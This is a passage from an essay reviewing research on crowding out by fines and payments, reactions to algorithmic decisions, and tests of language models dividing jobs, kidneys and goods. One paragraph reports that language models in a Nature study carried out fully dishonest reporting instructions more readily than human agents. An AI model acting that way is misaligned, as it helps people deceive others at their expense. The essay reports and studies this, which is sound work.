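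Nguyen concedes much of this. He thinks that cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates are worth pursuing with a precise shared target, and he proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others as individuals or small communities. He also accepts that institutions can use metrics and that people can work with them, but he objects to people adopting them as their own values. That distinction seems right, but it may be hard to maintain at work. A hospital that wants shorter waits would like its nurses to care about waiting times, and nurses who don't care about the figure may be more willing to fake it.

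According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026), Nguyen's latest book extends the argument to AI. Software that predicts student success by graduation rates ignores whether students become more curious or creative, and machine-learning systems trained on an institution's records are likely to reproduce the gaps in those records.

Nguyen relies on fieldwork by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder to show that value capture happens. They studied American law schools after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them. Before the rankings, applicants often chose between schools with different missions, such as corporate law or serving a poor community. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some were being prudent, since employers read the rankings too,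 so it is hard to tell how many had changed what they wanted.

An experiment can isolate the effect of measurement by attaching no reward or penalty to the number. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin had people colour shapes, walk or read, and let some of them see how much they had done. Those who saw the figures tended to do more but enjoyed it less, and were less inclined to carry on afterwards. This supports Nguyen's claim that scores can spoil an activity. It is weaker evidence for value capture, because someone who had adopted the score as a goal would have wanted to keep raising it.

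### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on crowding out, conducted at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children, but the contract didn't mention any penalty. For four weeks the researchers counted late parents. Then six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

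The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the weekly counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. With about 34 children in each of these centres, nearly nine in ten pick-ups were still on time.

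Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the first, parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, and at 10 shekels it was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. They have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

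The other explanation doesn't depend on kindness or guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the owner would do if they came late too often, and she might have expelled their child. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. They had no reason to change their minds when she dropped the fine, so they kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini use a simple game to show that completely selfish parents would behave this way.

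They say that their data can't rule out either explanation. Only the first fits the claim that numbers erode care, because in the second the fine had no motive to crowd out except the parents' fear of something worse.

They do report another experiment that is harder to explain by fear. They paid students 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. One group also got a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer, two others got one or three shekels, and a fourth heard nothing about extra money. The students who got a tenth of a shekel did worse than every other group, including the one with no bonus. Mentioning a trivial payment may have made them see the test as a badly paid job.

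The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes for a repeat of the day-care study, and the researchers arranged for him to be able to phone the managers to ask about it. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) covered ten centres over 18 weeks and found that lateness again rose under the fine, and this time rose further after the fine ended. The families that were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. But the same team ran the repeat with nearly the same design, so it isn't an independent replication.

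Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result with a different method. In *Is a fine still a price?*, they described the day-care situation to people online and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, a fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers didn't find the shift in moral attitudes that the first explanation predicts. But people may be bad at foreseeing how a fine would affect them, and the participants weren't keeping a real teacher waiting.

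A real fine did reduce late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. According to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014), the town's 32 after-school centres recorded an average of about 159 late pick-ups a month in 2012 and 96 in 2013, after the fine was introduced. The mayor had complained about a parent who arrived an hour late after staff saw them shopping in Monoprix. Before setting the penalty, the town formed a working group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

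Deschamps and Pénin suggest that involving parents and appealing to their consideration for staff protected the moral motive. That is plausible, but the threat of exclusion also removed the reassurance that Haifa's parents may have taken from their fine. There was no comparison group, so part of the fall in lateness could have had other causes. The case still shows that a fine needn't make people less punctual, and that how an institution introduces one may matter as much as the amount.

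### Paying for blood and vaccines

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would undermine the generosity that leads people to give it. Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested whether payment reduces the supply of donors. They invited students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that new donors need, and analysed the choices of 262 who weren't already donors. Some were offered no payment, some were offered 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and others could choose between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

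| Group | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The fall from 43 to 33 per cent was small enough to be chance. Among women the fall was statistically significant, while about a third of men agreed whatever the offer. But Mellström and Johannesson hadn't predicted a difference between men and women or designed the study to detect one, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect that isn't there. The result for the charity option is still consistent with the theory that people give partly to show that they are generous, which is harder when they are paid. Being able to give the money away would solve that problem.

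Trials with actual donations mostly show the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014, *Rewarding Volunteers*) worked with the American Red Cross to offer people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. The cards made people more likely to donate, and larger ones had a greater effect. Some of the gain came from donors who changed where or when they gave, so results from a single blood drive would have overstated the benefit. The researchers found no long-term increase or decrease in giving.

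The same three economists reviewed this kind of evidence in *Science* in 2013. They found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations, the exception being a free cholesterol test, according to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* They also had data on blood safety for 15 of the rewards and found no effect on safety. Macis has said the results conflict with earlier findings because many of those came from surveys and laboratory scenarios with hypothetical questions.

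The size of the reward seems to matter. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial in Argentina in which only the more valuable rewards increased blood donations. But a systematic review by Niza and colleagues, which *A fair exchange* cites in a discussion of paying kidney donors, found that incentives made no difference to the likelihood of giving blood. On that reading, payment wastes money but doesn't drive donors away.

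People could give more blood while caring less about strangers, so an increase in donations doesn't settle Titmuss's worry. A Swedish study of vaccination looked at motives as well as behaviour. In 2021, researchers offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) to take a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and offered 3,888 others nothing. The payment raised uptake by 4 percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues then followed both groups to see what else had changed (*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, 2023).

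Months later, people who had received the offer were no less likely than the others to take a second or third dose without payment. They also gave as much to a charity that supplies vaccines and trusted the authorities as much. The researchers quote Michael Sandel's warning that such payments erode "people's sense of obligation", but the two groups differed by 0.001 standard deviations on a scale of moral obligation to get vaccinated. For all 21 outcomes, the researchers could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

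This is strong evidence that a single payment doesn't corrupt the person offered it, but it is less informative about a society in which everyone is paid for doing their duty. Schneider and colleagues compared people living in the same country, so if the payments had weakened a shared norm, they would have affected both groups equally and the comparison would have missed it. In the United States, they also told some residents about their state's vaccine payments and again found no harm. But that study tested what people thought after hearing about a programme, and a norm may weaken because people see their neighbours behaving differently.

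The Haifa study had a better chance of detecting this because the fine applied to whole centres. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that one late parent keeps a teacher from going home, but a second adds almost nothing to her burden. Once several parents are late, the others have less reason to hurry. A small effect on each person could therefore become a large effect on the group, and might persist after its cause was gone.

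### What rewards do to enjoyment

Psychologists have studied rewards for much longer, usually with puzzles or games. In a typical experiment, some participants solve puzzles for a reward and others for nothing. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzles and some magazines, and records how long they keep solving puzzles for fun.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled the results of 128 such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewards for completing a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.36 standard deviations, so the average rewarded person persisted for less time than about 64 per cent of unrewarded people. Praise increased that time, and rewards didn't reduce it when the task was boring to begin with. Rewards may therefore reduce enjoyment more for a carer who likes her clients than for a warehouse worker who finds the job dull.

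But less free play may not mean worse work. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) combined 40 years of research on more than 200,000 people and found that those who enjoyed a task tended to do it better, even when they also had incentives. Enjoyment predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, though incentives were better at predicting quantity. Much of this evidence is correlational, and doing a job well may make people enjoy it. Still, it fits the carer's situation, because her employer can pay for more visits but still depend on her goodwill for what happens during them.

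Incentives sometimes weaken a good motive, especially when they are small and reward something people already like doing. They can also encourage good conduct, as they did among blood donors in the Red Cross trial. Most of the trials with real blood and real vaccines are evidence against the claim that measurement and payment always crowd out kindness.

### Being judged by an algorithm

Researchers who study automated judgement usually keep the decision the same and change only whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) did this with decisions about employees in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, using four laboratory experiments with 798 people and one with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought the process was less fair when an algorithm made the decision. They assumed it had reduced the employee to numbers and ignored qualities and circumstances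 that are hard to count.

They may often be right about what the algorithm ignores, but a person who considers everything can still judge less accurately. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared statistical rules with expert judgement in 136 studies, mostly about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small share of the studies. An employer can therefore have to choose between a process that staff consider fair and one that makes fewer mistakes about them.

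Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people about automated decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and insurance. *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* takes its title from a participant's complaint. Some participants thought it undignified for a machine to judge them at all. Others thought it unfair to judge one person by what similar people had done, though a bank manager who relies on experience does much the same. The researchers also varied the type of explanation people received, but this mattered mainly when people saw several types and could compare them. They concluded that there may be no best way to explain such a decision.

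*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa and colleagues, 2022) asked people to imagine themselves as patients receiving good or bad news. Either a human or an AI system diagnosed them or decided whether they would receive a scarce medical resource. Participants saw AI as more dehumanising. Whether they felt respected depended more on who made the decision when it was a diagnosis, but more on whether they got what they needed when it was about a scarce resource. Patients who are denied a scarce resource may therefore care less than critics of automated rationing expect about whether a doctor or a machine made the choice.

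People can also react worse to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek report four experiments. In two of them, people came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In another, people who imagined working in a call centre felt they had less autonomy and were more inclined to resist when an algorithm evaluated them. Telling them that the algorithm was there to help them improve reduced both reactions.

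Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found nearly the opposite in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021). People were more willing to let an employer track their behaviour if technology alone handled the results, because they worried less about being judged. The two findings can be reconciled by looking at how the results are used. Private feedback from a machine spares people embarrassment, but a machine that also decides their pay has power over them, and they can't reason with it. If so, employers could avoid much of the resentment by changing what they use the monitoring for.

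In other cases, people like algorithms or don't mind them. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked participants to make estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and found that they gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Taking advice about a song is different from being judged. But when Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) described consequential decisions in health, justice and the media to a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands, participants often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher.

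Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, studied people who had applied for something, such as a loan or membership of a club. Applicants were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, because they found it harder to take the acceptance as a compliment. Rejected applicants reacted much the same whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision, which fits poorly with the idea that machines make rejection more humiliating. The results suggest that people miss somebody's good opinion, which an algorithm can't give them.

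### Treating other people worse

The fear that scoring will weaken compassion mainly concerns how people treat one another. Armin Granulo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*. People were less willing to help their colleagues when an algorithm, rather than a human manager, assigned or evaluated their work. The researchers argue that this happens because algorithmic management leads workers to see one another more as objects, or as means of getting a job done.

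Of these studies, this one comes closest to the claim that scoring weakens care, and it is worth repeating over longer periods. People may be less helpful in the first weeks of an unfamiliar system and then recover as they get used to it. Helpfulness could also decline further if new recruits never learn that helping was once normal. To find out, an employer would have to run both systems in different branches for several years. Even that wouldn't show what happens to children who grow up with scores at school and then face them again at work and in the benefits office.

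An AI system can also make it easier for people to do wrong without explicitly asking for it. In a *Nature* study, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die and report the number, with more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported their own rolls. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About three-quarters stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, such as what to report after rolling a two, but fewer than one in five did when they only had to set a goal by choosing a point between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

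The difference between rules and goals suggests that vague instructions cause much of the harm. Instead of writing "report a six", people could turn a dial towards profit and let the machine produce the false report. A minister who tells an agency to maximise savings is in a similar position, and might not have been willing to sign an order to reject valid claims. If the agency has human staff, some may refuse. Köbis and colleagues also found that human agents were less likely than the language models they tested to carry out fully dishonest instructions. But the stakes were small and nobody could identify a victim, so the figures may not apply to an official who knows that families will lose their income.

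### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

Most studies of dignity under algorithms measure whether people feel respected, and people can be wrong about this. Formosa's participants felt less respected when they didn't get what they needed, although the decision maker had treated them no differently. Part of what they reported as disrespect was probably disappointment. People can also fail to notice disrespect. If a clerk chats warmly to Cal and then throws away his application, Cal goes home pleased even though the clerk has treated him with contempt.

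Kantians would say Cal's dignity doesn't depend on his feelings, so no survey could show whether an algorithm respects it. They would ask whether anyone considered his case and whether he could challenge the result. Utilitarians have more use for these experiments, because feeling humiliated makes a person's life worse even when nobody has wronged them. If dignity is instead a status that a community gives its members, widespread feelings of humiliation would be some evidence that the community was withdrawing it.

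Feelings can also be too mild for the wrong that causes them. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022) told people about discrimination in hiring and found less moral outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because people didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. The rejected applicants lost the same jobs in both cases. An employer who replaced a biased manager with an equally biased system might receive fewer complaints, and could easily mistake that for treating people better.

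## Tests of AI systems as allocators

People's reactions to an algorithm's decision don't reliably show whether the decision was good. Researchers have therefore begun to ask AI systems to divide scarce goods in invented cases, and to compare the results with those of simple rules or with people's choices. Most of these researchers test large language models, which power chatbots and are coming into use in hiring, education and health care.

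### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town. Each model assigned jobs one at a time to 12 townspeople, who earned a commission for every job they received, even if they failed at it. The instructions were to divide the jobs fairly and efficiently, but they didn't specify how much each goal mattered. Each of the 63 simulations had 50 jobs and lasted roughly 100 rounds, because the mayor could give a failed job to somebody else. After each round, the model was shown how many jobs each person had received, how well they had done, and running figures for inequality and efficiency.

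The inequality figure is the Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes. It is the sum of the differences between the amounts every two people receive, divided by the number of people times the total. If Ana, Ben and Cal get 6, 4 and 2 of the helper's 12 hours, the differences are 2, 4 and 2, so the Gini is 8 / (3 × 12), or 0.22. Equal shares give 0. If Ana gets all 12 hours, the differences add up to 24 and the Gini is 0.67, the maximum for three people. The maximum gets closer to 1 as the group grows.

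The benchmark defines fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so these three divisions have a fairness of 0.78, 1 and 0.33. When some people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, fairness is the fraction who get something. A fairness of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as splitting all the work equally among six of the 12 townspeople.

The townspeople were smaller language models and their jobs were maths problems and factual questions, so efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing time they took. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency. The table compares the best and worst models with four simple rules. The overall scores don't exactly equal the product of the other two columns, presumably because the researchers averaged each column over the simulations.

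| Who assigns the jobs | Fairness | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule (whoever has had the fewest jobs) | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule (one of the few with the best return so far) | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 on its high setting, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
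| Mixed rule (one of the six with the best return so far) | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Only five of the 20 models scored higher than random choice. None beat the fairness rule or the efficiency rule, although a person could apply either rule by hand using figures the models could see.

The score is the product of fairness and return, so halving fairness leaves it unchanged if the return doubles. The efficiency rule ranked second, above every model, even though it left the work about as concentrated as if three people had shared it and nine had got none. Few critics of maximising would agree with that ranking. The fairness rule is a better yardstick because it was far more equal than any model and still had a higher return than the least efficient one.

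### Unequal without being efficient

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian by default, but the researchers seem to be describing a preference for output. Utilitarians care about welfare, and the benchmark measures a person's welfare by the number of jobs they receive. On that measure, moving a job from one person to another leaves total welfare unchanged. If a first commission does a household more good than a tenth, a utilitarian would even have a reason to spread the work out. The townspeople are programs, so the allocations did not affect anyone's actual welfare.

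The models weren't very good at maximising output either. Their returns ranged from 34.93 to 69.46, so the most efficient model achieved 57 per cent of the efficiency rule's return. GPT-5's return was only 14 per cent higher than the fairness rule's, and its allocation was less than half as fair.

The researchers could fairly reply that all 20 models leaned the same way, with a higher return than random choice and less equality, and that a mayor with two goals shouldn't have to match a rule with one. But the models gave up a lot of equality for little extra return. If the mayor had used the fairness rule for half of the completed jobs and the efficiency rule for the rest, a rough calculation gives a fairness of about 0.6 and a return of about 59, for a score of about 35.

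One reason may be that the models relied on credentials. At the start, each model received a table of the townspeople's scores on standard tests. For nine of the 20 models, the number of jobs people received correlated more strongly with these scores than with their actual returns. With Grok 4, the correlation was 0.88 for the test scores and 0.26 for the returns. The table covered ability but left out cost, so a mayor who relied on it would tend to pick able but expensive workers. This is closer to the familiar complaint about merit systems, that they reward qualifications instead of work, than to any complaint about utilitarianism.

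The instructions also strongly affected how the models divided the work. When the researchers limited nine models to a one-sentence explanation of each choice, eight of them divided the work less equally. Shi and colleagues describe this as becoming more utilitarian, but in their detailed figures the return rose for five models and fell for four. When they added a threat of penalties for high inequality in another test, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70, while its return fell from 71.8 to 53.2. If one added passage can move a model that far, we can infer little from its default division about how it would divide work under another employer's instructions.

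### Three goods and two people

Counting jobs works only if everyone wants the same thing. When tastes differ, a division can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to Ana and Ben. Ana values a bicycle at 45, a radio at 20 and a lamp at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What is good about it |
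|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Both are equally satisfied |
| Bicycle | Radio | 45 | 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Bicycle | Radio and lamp | 45 | 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Bicycle and lamp | Radio | 80 | 40 | The total is highest |

Economists call a division envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share. In the table, the first two divisions leave one item unused.

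Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, who had asked people for the fairest division. They put each problem 100 times to four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People often chose the division that left everyone equally satisfied. The models rarely chose that division unless it was also envy-free. Some problems included money that could make up for an unequal division of the goods, but only GPT-4o made much use of it. When the instructions didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total value of the goods to the people who received them, so "utilitarian" fits better here than it did in the mayor's town.

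When the researchers instead listed several divisions and asked the models to pick the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose the most equal one. Proposing a division requires searching through many combinations, so the models may have missed the equal division rather than rejected it. An official could therefore get a less equal budget by asking a model to draw one up than by asking it to choose from a list.

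The models were not necessarily wrong to differ from people. In the example, choosing the equal division over the envy-free one closes a gap of 5 but leaves both Ana and Ben worse off.

### Who should get the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, using choices that earlier researchers had put to people. When one patient was better on every count, typically more than 90 per cent of people chose the same patient, and the models nearly always agreed with them. In several of the cases that had divided a sample of 150 people, most models preferred the patient whom the majority had turned down.

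The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and to the hours a week the patient would work after the transplant. People cared more about how long the patient had been waiting. Of these results, the weight on working hours comes closest to critics' fear that a machine would treat productive people as more worth saving.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of choice. Most didn't want to consider working hours. Some thought the hours were medically irrelevant, and others thought it unfair to allocate a kidney based on productivity. But three said that being able to work might indicate a good quality of life after the operation. The models may have learned the same association and used work as a proxy for health. Either way, Cal would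 lose out if something unrelated to his kidneys kept him from working.

The models were also more rigid than people. In a comparison with 289 people, both groups generally favoured a 30-year-old patient over a 70-year-old. People sometimes made an exception when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer, but two DeepSeek models never did. In another set of 14 choices, about 17 per cent of people's answers differed from the most common one, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent in repeated runs of eight models.

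Dickerson and colleagues then let everyone flip a coin instead of choosing. People did this fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Offering other ways to avoid a choice, such as answering that both patients deserved the kidney, made little difference. The models' rare use of the coin may matter because, as Raz argues, some options have no common scale. If neither patient has the better claim, a coin gives both a chance, while a model that always picks the same patient chooses as if that patient's claim were clearly better.

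Some of the choices in the interviews were close. In one pair, 12 of the 20 people chose the first patient and eight chose the second. If a hundred hospitals faced that choice and each left it to one such person, the second patient would get the kidney in about 40 of them. If they all used the same model, and it always made the same choice, the second patient would get the kidney in all of them or none. Consistency can prevent favouritism, but it is harder to defend when thoughtful people disagree. Four of the 20 also changed an opinion during the interview.

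Training can bring models' choices closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues used the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four small models on 30 decisions from each person and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the share of choices that the best model predicted correctly from 58 to 77 per cent, or from 45 to 66 per cent when a coin flip was also an option. A decision tree, a simple flowchart of yes-or-no questions, did about as well after training on the same data.

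After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. They had not learned what makes people hesitate, and some of that may be impossible to learn from such sparse descriptions. Six of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Most of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously and with human oversight.

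### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of a recipient, who has a stake in the division, whereas an allocator usually has none. In the main scenario, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. In one case, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which they value at $73. This is more than a quarter of the total ($59), but the pirate might prefer another pirate's share. The researchers already had answers from 150 people, and they asked each model the same questions in the same order.

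The models found far fewer shares acceptable than people did. People who could see what everyone had received found 86 per cent of the shares that met at least a loose standard of fairness acceptable. The figure for GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026 and the newest in any of these studies, was 19 per cent. The newer reasoning models accepted nearly all envy-free divisions and rejected most others.

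This can be reconciled with Hosseini and Khanna's finding that models tolerate more inequality than people do, because the models in both studies favoured envy-free divisions, which can be quite unequal. For example, a person who gets the one thing they love may be far happier than a neighbour who prefers their own share but doesn't much like anything on offer. The models were also dividing goods in the earlier study, but judging their own share in this one. A model could therefore reject divisions that cause envy but accept unequal ones, and the standard of fairness it applies in one task can't be assumed to hold in another.

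Han and colleagues also offered swaps. The models took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would help both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that left them worse off and helped another pirate, and a substantial share of people did. This is only weak evidence that the models were less compassionate, because a model has no use for a trophy, and some people may have misread the values and given things away by mistake. Still, a negotiating program that behaved this way would pass up chances to be generous that the person it represented might have taken.

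The researchers read the explanations that three of the models produced before answering. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal share or with what others had. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. The designers of a benefits system could therefore choose a standard of fairness without realising it, by how they word the question.

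Fine-tuning also worked less well than it had for kidneys. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, improved mainly by giving the most common human answer, and the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 fell by over 40 per cent on questions about swaps. Han and colleagues think existing sets of human answers are too small to teach a model the range of people's views. More advanced models didn't close the gap either. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individuals' answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4.

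### Exchange rates between lives

All these tests concern a particular division, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a model's whole scale of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

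From the answers, they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for each event, using the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth 1 unit more than y on average and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The larger models' answers fitted this pattern better. They also rarely went in circles, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have real value systems.

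In the best-known result, the researchers compared numbers of people saved and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a preference would be unacceptable in software used by a health ministry, but the ratio depends heavily on how it is calculated. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, so each additional life counts for less. Suppose saving N people is worth ln N, with a bonus of 2.3 if they are Japanese. One Japanese life is then worth 2.3, the same as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the model responded twice as strongly to numbers, so that saving N people was worth 2 ln N, the same bonus would imply a ratio of only about three to one. A large exchange rate can therefore result from a model responding too weakly to the number of lives saved, as people also do.

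The other main criticism is that a forced choice leaves no room for indifference. A model that weighs two lives equally still has to answer A or B, so a slight tendency towards one nationality can look like a considered preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that such measurements can change with small differences in how researchers present a question. Mazeika and colleagues did reverse the order of the options and combine the results, which corrects for any bias towards answering A. Even a slight tendency can also decide real cases if somebody uses the model to break ties.

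The kidney study found that offering a neutral option doesn't guarantee neutrality, and free-form answers are no more reliable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models about four moral dilemmas, changing the wording but not the facts. Up to 78 per cent of the pairs of answers conflicted in a case about lying to a mother with dementia, while few or none did in a case about funding busy or remote libraries. The higher figure probably overstates the problem, because the definition of a conflict was broad and included answers that differed mainly in emphasis.

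An agency could run a more direct test by taking a real application, changing only the applicant's nationality, and seeing whether the software's recommendation changes. This test doesn't require deciding whether the software has values.

### From a prompt to an office

A model's choices in response to a prompt are weak evidence of what would happen in an institution that used it. None of the tests included eligibility laws, staff who might ignore the model's recommendation, or claimants who could appeal. A model that favours hard-working patients can do little harm in a hospital that doesn't give it data on their working hours. Even a perfectly fair model can't help Cal if the benefits office has no money left.

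Institutions may also have little reason to let a language model make the final division. The fairness rule in the mayor's town fits in one sentence, costs almost nothing to run and beat every model. Institutions are more likely to have a model read Cal's letter and rate his need, then use a published rule to decide the division. The danger would then be that the model underrates people who write badly or don't complain, so that the rule consistently passes them over. None of these studies tested for that.

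The tests are further limited by the age of the models, nearly all of which date from 2024 or 2025. Their developers have since released more capable ones. GPT-5.6-Terra's results suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a model closer to people's judgements, but they cover only one model in one scenario. An office about to adopt a system would learn more by running it alongside its staff on real applications for a few months, without acting on the results, and then investigating the cases where the system and staff disagreed.

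The tests are still useful as warnings. If a model gives weight to working hours when all the facts are in a short table, its buyers should check whether it does the same with a long file. The effect of a single threat in the prompt also suggests that whoever writes the instructions has considerable power over who gets what, perhaps without any public record.

### Systems designed to redistribute

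The way language models divide resources is largely a by-product of their training. Earlier researchers built AI systems specifically to distribute income, and chose the systems' objectives with fairness in mind.

In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2022, simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. An AI planner set their income taxes and shared the revenue equally among them. Its objective was total output multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, much like the score for the mayors. The planner learned over many simulated lifetimes which taxes raised this product, rather than trying to satisfy both goals from a written instruction. A 2020 version of the work reported a result 16 per cent better than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez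 achieved.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about people gaming a measure. But real taxpayers have accountants and can move abroad, and they have far less time to adapt to a new tax than the simulated workers, who had thousands of simulated years.

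Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let people decide what counted as a good distribution. In their 2022 study, often called Democratic AI, four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes.

Suppose Ana has 10 coins and puts in 4, while Ben has 4 and puts in all of them. A rule that pays people by the amount they contribute would pay them the same. The AI system's rule gave more weight to the share of their coins that people contributed, so it would favour Ben. It gave very little to players who put in less than about half of what they had. In votes among real players, a majority preferred this rule to the standard alternatives, including equal shares and payment by contribution.

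This is a kind of merit system that adjusts for how much each person started with, and many people would find it fairer than paying by output. It wouldn't help Cal much, though, because every player in the game had some coins to contribute, so the voters never had to decide what they owed to somebody who had none. A majority could also vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. Koster and colleagues said they weren't proposing that AI systems govern.

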